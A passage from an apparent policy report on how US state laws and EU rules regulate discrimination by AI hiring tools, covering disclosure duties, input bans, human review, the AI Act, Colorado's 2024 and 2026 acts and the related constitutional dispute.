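Several American states have confirmed in legislation or regulations that discrimination law covers hiring software. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to give notice that they use AI for these purposes.

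The Illinois law combines a prohibition with a disclosure rule. The notice could tell people that a tool exists, but it would not give them the tool's results by group. The chain could also dispute whether the ban on zip codes applies. If it scores commuting distance to find managers who can get to work on time, it will say that it uses location to measure punctuality and not as a proxy for race.

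California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, paid more attention to evidence. Under regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025, employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The scores should therefore still exist if an applicant sues after two years. The regulations also treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, even if it does the screening through software, which is close to Lin's reasoning in *Mobley*.

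The most unusual provision in the regulations allows a court in a discrimination case to consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what the results were and what the employer did about them. The regulations do not require testing, but an employer that has not tested its tool may find it harder to defend itself.

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but its practical effect may be smaller than that suggests because federal law already prevents employers from escaping liability by handing a discriminatory task to someone else. The ban also helps only claimants whose evidence is strong enough to require a response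 from the employer.

### How disclosure and liability depend on each other

More than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys cited by Claims Journal, yet there have been few lawsuits over it. Experts say this is because such cases are complex and many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI. If they are right, the ban on discrimination has gone largely unenforced against these tools, partly because applicants lack the information that disclosure rules are supposed to provide.

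*Mobley* supports this argument. The plaintiffs persuaded a judge on the novel legal question of whether a vendor can be liable, but they may still lose because they cannot show whom the software scored or how old those people were. Disclosure is not always necessary, since iTutorGroup's age limit came to light when a single applicant tried a second time. But explicit rules like that one are the easiest for an employer to avoid, and a model that learns from past hiring decisions can discriminate without them.

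Disclosure depends on liability too. The federal workforce reports are useful in *Mobley* because discrimination law gives the plaintiffs a use for them. Liability should also give vendors and employers a reason to examine their tools before anyone sues. It seems to have had some effect of this kind on Workday, whose lawyers organised bias tests to advise the company on the law.

Those tests also illustrate the main objection, that a company that fears a lawsuit may avoid testing or test in a way that keeps the results secret. In response to Beeler's ruling, Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend the second approach, with lawyers directing the bias testing. Private testing can still lead a vendor to correct its model, but a vendor may also leave a disparity in place, and applicants would have no way to tell which it had done.

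Employers' fear of testing their tools may be somewhat exaggerated. Under Lin's 2024 ruling, knowing about a disparity does not by itself turn an unintended effect into intentional discrimination. Careful tests can also help an employer justify its tool or find a better one. But the incentives are still poor if a company can keep bad results secret and faces no consequences for having no results.

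California's regulations give employers with good test results a reason to disclose them. An employer that wants credit for its tests would normally have to reveal them, because American courts do not usually let a party rely on privileged material while withholding it from the other side. If some employers disclosed their results, a court could ask why another had none to offer. *Danfoss* puts similar pressure on a secretive employer by making it prove that its system is fair.

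That pressure is limited in the United States, where courts generally do not count a company's claim of attorney-client privilege against it. Courts have not yet settled whether, under the California regulations, an employer that tested its tool, found a disparity and kept the result privileged should be treated as having no evidence of testing.

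## Bans on particular tools, human review and duties before use

Lawsuits over hiring tools begin only after an employer has rejected someone, but legislators can act earlier by banning a technique, requiring a person to make the decision, or making vendors and employers check a tool before it is used. An applicant can show that an employer broke such a rule without proving a statistical disparity. But an employer could obey all of these rules and still reject women or black applicants at a higher rate, so the rules' value depends on how employers, reviewers and vendors respond.

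### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices and sets duties for a much larger group of high-risk systems. Two of the bans matter for hiring. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The EU bans companies from selling or using AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces or education from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, announced in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), interpret "workplace" broadly. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that under this interpretation, the ban applies to employers as well as vendors, from recruitment to dismissal.

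The ban on biometric categorisation covers AI that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover inferences about sex, age or disability, so a tool that estimated an applicant's age from her face would not break this ban. However, an employer that rejected her because of the estimate could be liable for direct discrimination.

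It is harder to tell which tools the ban on emotion recognition covers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotion recognition during recruitment as a banned use, but puts software that infers emotions from written text outside the ban. If the retail chain's video-interview tool reports that a candidate's face looks anxious, the chain is banned from using it. If the tool transcribes her answers and reports that her wording seems anxious, this ban probably does not apply. It is less clear whether the ban covers a tool that uses her face to score "conscientiousness", because conscientiousness is a personality trait and the vendor may say that the tool never infers an emotion.

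There is a good case for singling out software that infers emotions from faces. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial products of this kind. One rated black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. The other rated black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Telling an applicant that an employer uses such a tool would not help her much, because she cannot change how it rates her face.

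The ban may still have had little effect on hiring. The video-interview vendor HireVue announced in January 2021, four years before the ban applied, that it had stopped analysing faces. No published study appears to compare selection rates before and after the ban.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive restricts more kinds of data, but only for people who work through apps, about 43 million in the EU. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. They also may not use any personal data to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, disability, health or religion. The directive would stop a platform from guessing someone's ethnicity from a name and postcode, which the AI Act's ban on biometric sorting would not. The directive's bans apply from the start of recruitment. The directive also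 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker.

Most EU countries have not yet put these rules into national law, although the deadline was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reported in Hungarian in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had put the rules into law, not including Lithuania. They found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

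Until a country passes a law to implement a directive, workers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The CJEU can fine governments for delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for passing its whistle-blower law late. Further legislation may not always help workers, though. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law.

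### Why deleting a field leaves a proxy

Bans on inputs rest on the assumption, only partly true, that information cannot affect a decision if the tool never receives it. For example, suppose the retail chain trains a model on 100 men and 100 women who sought promotion to branch manager. Its managers favoured men, and promoted 50 men and 30 women. Forty of the women and ten of the men had taken a career break, but this did not affect anyone's chances.

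If the model knows each person's sex, it learns to prefer men and gives career breaks no weight. If the developer deletes the sex field, the model finds this pattern instead:

- With a career break: 12 of 40 women and 5 of 10 men promoted, or 17 of 50 (34%)
- Without a career break: 18 of 60 women and 45 of 90 men promoted, or 63 of 150 (42%)

The model now gives lower scores to people with career breaks, because someone with a break is more likely to be a woman. If the chain rejects everyone whose predicted chance is below 40%, 90% of men and 60% of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.67. Deleting the field helped, because the original model would have passed every man and no woman at that cut-off. But it left a large disparity and newly penalised men who had taken breaks. With more information that correlates with sex, such as part-time work or membership of a women's network, the model could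 reproduce more of the managers' original bias.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a different remedy, in which the developer includes the protected characteristic when training the model, then gives everyone the same value for it when scoring. In the example, career breaks would again carry no weight. A strict ban on collecting data about protected characteristics would rule out this method, which is one reason the AI Act lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias under safeguards.

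The same limit appears in real hiring. The pymetrics games contained no overt demographic information, yet *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found adverse impact on black applicants for some positions.

### Hiding criminal records

Human recruiters can also guess information that the law hides from them. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. Supporters hoped these laws would help black men in particular, because they are more likely than white men to have a record.

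In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested the effects of ban-the-box laws. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its law. They randomly varied whether the applicant's name suggested he was black or white and whether he had a felony conviction.

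Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. But when these employers removed the question, the racial gap in callbacks widened. White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterwards. The employers apparently assumed that black applicants were more likely to have a record, and black applicants without one could no longer show it on the form.

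The experiment suggests that banning an input can backfire when employers still want the information it provided. It does not show that every such ban is counterproductive, and it measured only callbacks for young men in two places. Employers that treated race as a sign of criminality were breaking discrimination law, and stricter enforcement might have prevented some of the harm.

The same could happen with a model if its developer removed criminal records but kept names or postcodes. A regulator could check for this by changing the name on an application and running the model again, which would be easier than questioning thousands of recruiters. But the regulator would need access to the model.

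### California's rule on dismissals

Legislators can require a person to make the decision instead of limiting what a tool may use. The GDPR does this for decisions that would otherwise be solely automated, with some exceptions. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, does it for discipline and dismissal. Its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

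The person who corroborates a decision based primarily on an automated system must use material such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews or the personnel file. Workers must also receive written notice that AI was the main basis for the decision, a description of the data it used and the name of someone who can explain more. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) takes these details from a CNBC report. A worker who receives this notice might be able to point out, for example, that the system had counted approved sick leave as absence.

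None of this covers hiring, and an earlier veto may explain why. A broader bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell applicants when they used automated systems in hiring decisions, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice duties would apply to even the most innocuous tools. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* describes the new law as an updated version that addresses his concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the narrower version, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua reported.

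SB 7 would not have required a human decision in hiring either, only in discipline, dismissal and the deactivation of workers' accounts.

Human review is also more practical for dismissals than for hiring. An employer dismisses relatively few people and has records of their work. The retail chain has 500 applicants for one job and little besides their applications to compare with the tool's scores. If a recruiter spent ten minutes on each of the 470 applications that the chain now rejects unread, the review would take about 78 hours, and the chain would lose much of the benefit of using the tool.

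### How reviewers respond to a biased tool

A rule that merely required human review would change little at most companies. A 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without such review. Whether reviewers correct a biased tool matters more.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications; two were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants received no advice in the first scenario. In the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from what they believed was an AI system.

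The moderate bias was realistic because the researchers based it on how three language models had ranked similar CVs. Severely biased recommendations favoured both candidates from one of the groups being compared and neither from the other. The researchers analysed 1,526 scenarios after excluding those in which participants had chosen the unqualified candidate or seen recommendations at the wrong rates.

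Participants had to choose an odd number of people, so one group always had a majority. The table gives the estimated share of choices with a white majority for well-paid jobs. The impact ratios follow from those shares.

| Recommendations | Choices with a white majority | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 (white) |
| Neutral | 49% | 0.98 (white) |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 0.71 (non-white) |
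| Favour only white candidates | 90% | 0.58 (non-white) |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 0.71 (white) |
| Favour only non-white candidates | 9% | 0.57 (white) |

People who chose almost evenly on their own reproduced the moderate bias nearly exactly. They resisted severe bias a little. Their ratio was 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 that would have resulted from always accepting both recommended white candidates and adding one other qualified person. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were sometimes strongly influenced by them.

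Training might help, but the evidence is thin. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. However, none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test before choosing candidates and those who took it afterward was statistically significant.

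The experiment probably exaggerates how closely professional recruiters follow a tool. The participants had little time and no stake in the hires, and the candidates were about equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter who knows the job and has to work with the person hired may examine candidates more carefully. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research on hiring with fewer applications in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. This shows that recruiters sometimes depart from a tool's ranking, but not whether doing so makes the outcome fairer.

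Peng and colleagues (2022) found more varied effects in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. Participants used several kinds of model to match people's biographies to occupations. Some models reduced the bias in the joint decisions and others increased it. A legislator therefore cannot assume that adding a human reviewer will remove a tool's bias, or that the joint decisions will always be as biased as the tool.

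Reviewers would probably do better if they judged applications before seeing the score, or saw a random sample of applicants the tool had ranked low. A law that requires only that a human make the decision doesn't require either step.

### Duties on vendors and employers

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are meant to make human review more demanding and to find faults before a tool is used on applicants. They cover AI intended for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Some tools that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task are exempt, but not if they profile people. The chain's ranking would therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter made every final decision, so the Act avoids much of the dispute over New York City's definition.

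| Stage | Vendor's main duties | Employer's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks; examine data for bias; document the tool; confirm that it meets the Act's requirements and register it | Appoint competent, trained reviewers with authority to act; inform staff and their representatives if the tool will affect them |
| During use | Monitor the tool and correct faults | Follow the instructions; check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative; keep logs for at least six months |
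| Toward applicants | No general duty to notify them | Tell them that it uses the tool to make or assist decisions about them; explain certain decisions on request |

The AI Act's right to an explanation would fill a gap in the GDPR, under which the Amsterdam court limited drivers' right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. An applicant could ask about the tool's role and the main elements of the decision even if a recruiter had genuinely considered her application. The decision would have to affect her significantly, and she would have to believe it had harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. As under the GDPR, the explanation would cover only her own case.

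The AI Act sets standards for hiring tools but normally lets vendors assess their own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor but sets no standard that the tool must meet. The Act does not set a maximum disparity, so vendors have to judge how much bias is acceptable. Parviainen concludes that EU law provides no systematic outside oversight of recruitment systems before use and leaves much of the enforcement to applicants. An applicant who wins a case may receive only money, because the job has gone to someone else.

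Zhang, a Harvard law student writing on OnLabor, is more optimistic, arguing that the logs would let regulators and rejected applicants reconstruct decisions and test for discrimination. This is plausible for regulators, which can demand the logs, but applicants have no general right to them.

The pymetrics study also shows why a check before use is not enough. Outside researchers had examined seven of the company's models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Once the models were in use, however, about 17% of positions in computing and mathematical jobs and 3% in sales jobs showed adverse impact on black applicants. A model that passes a test on one set of people can produce a disparity when a different mix of people applies.

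### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools because the technical standards vendors were supposed to follow were late. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so applicants will probably have to wait for it too. The bans on emotion recognition and biometric sorting still apply.

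For private employers, the duties will generally not apply to a tool already on the market by the new date of December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly, so a vendor could gain by launching before then. Hiring models need regular retraining, so regulators may have to decide whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

Some companies have acted early. Zhang reports that StepStone, a large job platform, audited its recommendation software for bias and published the results. But a company that volunteers for an audit may already be more careful than its competitors, so its example does not show how the others will behave.

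### Recruiters discriminate too

Whether restricting hiring software would leave applicants worse off depends on how people would treat them instead. The best recent measure of how large American employers treat similar applicants comes from the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), which served as a benchmark for the pymetrics study. Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 companies, up to 1,000 to each, and chose names at random to suggest the applicant's race and sex.

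A distinctively black name reduced an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost were due to the fifth of companies that discriminated most against them. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants, after limiting the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

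Companies contacted the black applicants at about 0.92 times the rate of the white applicants, close to the pooled ratio of 0.90 in the pymetrics data. These ratios don't show that people and software discriminate equally, because the fictitious applicants were equivalent by design, so their names caused the gap, whereas the real applicants to pymetrics may have differed in other ways. The experiment also recorded only whether a company made contact. Some of the companies probably used software to screen applications, so the results don't reflect the decisions of human recruiters alone.

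The results offer some support for duties on employers. Gaps were smaller at companies with more centralised recruitment and at federal contractors, which then had extra anti-discrimination duties. These are correlations, and companies that centralise recruitment or seek government contracts may differ in other ways.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) more directly compared the applicants whom recruiters at a large American company chose to interview with those that different algorithms would have chosen, using the company's records. A conventional model, trained to pick people like those who had succeeded before, selected candidates who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, but far fewer of them were black or Hispanic. Another model gave extra credit to candidates whose prospects were uncertain, so that the company would learn about groups it had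 seldom interviewed. It improved on the recruiters' hiring rate and selected a more diverse group.

The software could therefore be worse or better than the recruiters for black and Hispanic applicants, depending on its design. A general ban would exclude both models, while a duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives might lead an employer to choose the second. However, the researchers knew hiring outcomes only for applicants the company had interviewed, so they had to estimate how the others would have done.

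In the largest recent field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by people, and reported gender discrimination about half as often. This is good evidence that applicants can be treated acceptably in an automated interview when a person decides afterwards, but it does not show what happens when software rejects people whom no recruiter has considered.

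### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful experiment would randomly assign real applicants for the same jobs to recruiters alone, a tool alone, or a tool with a reviewer. Some reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the tool's score, and others would see the score first. Researchers would compare selection rates by race, sex, age and disability for each job. They would also need employers to interview some low-ranked applicants at random to find out how many capable people each process had rejected.

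Such a study would have to be large. If employers contact 25% of white applicants and 22.9% of black applicants, researchers need about 6,500 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. To show that another process eliminates the gap, they would need about 13,000 from each group under each process, or more than 50,000 in total. Few employers could supply that many applications for comparable jobs, so regulators or large vendors would probably have to organise the research.

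Researchers could run a cheaper test because only four countries legislated for the Platform Work Directive on time. They could compare suspensions, successful appeals and recruitment outcomes between those four and the late countries, before and after the change. They would need to check that outcomes had followed similar trends beforehand, because the four countries may already have been stricter.

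Under the AI Act, regulators could inspect a random sample of high-risk hiring tools and compare each vendor's own assessment with the tool's results in use. If vendors that had followed the required steps still sold tools that produced large, unjustified disparities, the EU would have reason to require independent testing or set firmer limits on results. If the inspected tools did better than comparable human screening, a broad ban would probably harm some of the applicants it was meant to protect.

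## Colorado's change from a duty of care to disclosure, and the constitutional objections

Colorado was the first American state to adopt broad duties like those the AI Act places on vendors and employers. It repealed them in May 2026, before they took effect, and replaced them with a law based mainly on disclosure. Disclosure was more politically acceptable in Colorado than a duty of care, but it may not do better in court. The company that sued over the first law also objects to compelled disclosure, and no judge appears to have ruled on its arguments.

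### Two Colorado laws compared

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), vendors and employers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance and other important services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful unequal treatment or impact, so whether a disparity was unacceptable depended on existing law, and the act set no maximum disparity.

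The 2024 act added a duty to look for discrimination. An employer had to run a risk-management programme, assess the tool's impact every year and after any major change, and check each year that the tool was not discriminating. An employer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Employers that followed these steps were presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they did not train the tool on their own data and met some other conditions.

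The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the 2024 act's duty of care, risk programme and impact assessments. It rewrites that act's requirements for notice, explanation, correction and human review.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by vendors and employers | Only what existing discrimination law requires |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most employers | Not required |
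| Public statement on managing discrimination risks | Required of vendors and most employers | Not required |
| What the vendor tells the employer | Uses, training data, limitations, and how it tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for use and review |
| Notice before a decision | Purpose and plain description of the tool, normally sent to each person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
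| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons, the tool's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role; more about the tool and data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
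| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the tool's last use | Records that show compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Sharing of liability for discrimination | No rule | Vendor and employer each answer for their share of the fault |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

Colorado's 2026 act drops the disclosures that dealt most directly with discrimination, although the change is usually described as a move towards transparency. Vendors no longer have to tell employers how they tested for bias, and nobody has to report discrimination to the attorney general.

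Some of the new wording is better for applicants. The act covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. A score that counts for half of a decision would qualify, but New York City's rules may not cover it. Under the act's definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence, and not default to the tool's output. But the act excludes advertising and search, so it probably does not cover software that selects who sees a job advert.

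### What a rejected applicant would get

Suppose the retail chain is hiring its branch manager in Colorado and rejects the woman its tool ranked 210th of 500. Under the 2024 act, the chain would have had to tell her the principal reasons for the rejection. If her career break had lowered her score more than anything else, those reasons should have included it.

Under the 2026 act, the chain might write only that a tool ranked the applications and that it interviewed the people at the top. If she asked for more, she would learn the tool's name, version and vendor, and that it used data such as her employment history. She might never learn that the career break mattered. But a person who reviews her case must have access to the principal factors behind the score, so the chain would need to have them available. The attorney general could require fuller disclosure to applicants, because the act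 requires him to clarify by regulation what these disclosures must contain.

She could also ask for a person to reconsider her application. The chain would have to reread only the applications of people who asked, which weakens a possible objection that rereading all 470 rejected applications is not commercially reasonable. If one in 20 of those applicants asked, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about four hours in total. The act does not require the chain to keep the job open in the meantime.

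Neither act would have given her the selection rates for men and women. Under the 2024 act, the chain would have had to analyse the risk of discrimination in an impact assessment, but she would have had no right to read it. The attorney general could demand the assessment, but it was exempt from the state's public-records law. She could not have sued over a breach of either act.

Her main loss is therefore the chain's duty to check whether its tool put women at a disadvantage, a check she would not have seen. It might have led the chain to fix the tool before she applied, or it might have produced a document that nobody read. Because the act never took effect, there is no evidence either way.

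She can still sue under Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act. The 2026 act helps her do so by stating that a vendor may also be liable, a question still being litigated under federal law in *Mobley v. Workday*. The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, and it bars both companies from using the automation as a defence.

The rule on shared fault could cost her money, though. Suppose a court awards her $50,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault. Unless existing law makes each company liable for the whole sum, she could collect only $20,000 from the chain and would have to get the rest from the vendor. The vendor is not liable if the chain used the tool in a way the vendor neither intended nor marketed.

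### Why the law changed

The 2024 act had less support than its replacement later gained. The state House passed it by 41 votes to 22, according to the record published with the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts.

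For two years, legislators could agree only to delay the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In August 2025 they moved its starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that a working group set up by Polis published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026, after consulting interested parties for about six months. Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) describes industry and the working group as the main influences on the new law's content.

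Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued the state on 9 April. The move away from the duty of care was already under way by then, as the working group's draft was three weeks old. The lawsuit may have made legislators act faster, as the approaching June deadline certainly did. On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. This was the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

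Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines, because legislators might soon replace the 2024 act. Legislators passed a replacement by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes support for the new act as broad and bipartisan.

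These events show that the duty of care was politically weak, but they do not show that it was unworkable. Employers predicted high costs, but nobody could measure them because no employer ever had to comply. Colorado kept its general ban on discrimination throughout, so the dispute was only over whether employers should have to search for discrimination in advance.

### The pause in enforcement

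The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce it then. An order by Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order covers both the 2024 act and any law that replaced it in the same legislative session. If the court has still not ruled in February 2027, an employer that gives applicants no notice that month could permanently escape a state penalty for that violation.

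xAI had until 11 June to file a new request aimed at the replacement. Enforcement was still suspended in October, as Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing on his proposed regulations for 26 October, and the act requires him to adopt them by 1 January. As of early December, neither final regulations nor a ruling on an injunction appears to have followed.

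xAI would have a harder case against the new law. A vendor has to supply documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed its product for influencing important decisions. The act also excludes general chatbots that nobody markets for such decisions, provided their terms of use forbid it. Unless xAI sells Grok for screening applicants or something similar, it may struggle to show that the act affects it.

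Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July against state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's act, even though the state had already repealed it.

Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would start small. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person would have to cover schools, lenders, landlords, insurers and others as well as employers. Applicants in Colorado should at least find it easier to complain than those in New York City, because employers must tell them when rejecting them that they used a tool. From January 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to fix violations within the 60 days allowed. Both the reporting duty and the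 60-day allowance expire in 2030.

### The equal-protection argument

The Justice Department claimed that the 2024 act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it made AI companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that developers would have to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics".

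It also objected to an exemption in the act, under which using an AI system solely to widen an applicant pool, to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, did not count as algorithmic discrimination. An employer could use software to advertise jobs to more women, for example, without breaching the act. The objection has some force, because the exemption favoured one purpose for taking race or sex into account. But the exemption applied only to this act, so an employer that rejected men because of their sex would still have broken federal law.

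Six weeks after joining the lawsuit, the department set out a fuller version of the argument in the opinion on Title VII by its Office of Legal Counsel. Three steps lead to its conclusion that unequal results should create liability only where intentional discrimination is likely:

- The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. A law that happens to affect one race more than another is not unconstitutional for that reason.
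- The government may classify people by race only if it passes strict scrutiny, the courts' most demanding test, and it may not pressure private companies to do what it could not do itself.
- Employers that fear liability for statistical gaps will choose their practices by the racial results. Even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

The opinion relies on a 2015 Supreme Court housing decision, in which the court accepted disparate-impact claims but warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. The opinion also cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the court read the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

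The Office of Legal Counsel derives three limits from these cases. Courts should presume that ordinary selection methods, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are related to the job. Claimants should have to identify the practice that caused the disparity and plead facts from the start showing that it did. They should also have to prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking its cost into account, and they should lose if that is reasonably debatable.

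Each limit would make a case against a hiring tool harder to win. Suppose the woman's expert finds a version of the chain's model that puts 14 women in the top 30 instead of 10, but predicts branch profits very slightly less accurately. Under the opinion, the chain could reject that version without risk. The pleading rule might stop her earlier, because she would need evidence about the model before a court had ordered anyone to produce it. Disclosure laws would then matter more, since she would have few other ways to get that evidence.

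The third step in the argument could also undermine disclosure. Suppose a vendor's audit shows an impact ratio of 0.7 for black applicants, and the vendor retrains its model to raise the ratio. If a change made to alter the racial balance is itself discrimination, applicants who would have passed under the old model might sue. A vendor could still drop an input because it predicts nothing useful. But supporters of published audits want vendors to act on low ratios, and a vendor that did so openly would take a legal risk.

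### Replies to the argument

The main reply is that the text Congress added to Title VII in 1991 makes a case depend on a practice's effects and the employer's business justification, and does not mention intent. The original ban, which the Office of Legal Counsel reads as concerned with motive, instead covers discrimination "because of" race or sex.

The history of the 1991 amendment makes the proposed presumption difficult to defend. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an employer need only produce evidence of a business justification, and that workers had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. The amendment overrode that part of the decision and put the burden of persuasion on employers. Presuming that tests are job related would return much of that burden to workers.

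*Griggs* is an even more direct obstacle. The opinion lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices courts should presume to be job related, but the power company in *Griggs* lost over almost the same two requirements. The Supreme Court also said there that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Lower courts have to follow *Griggs* until the Supreme Court overrules or reinterprets it.

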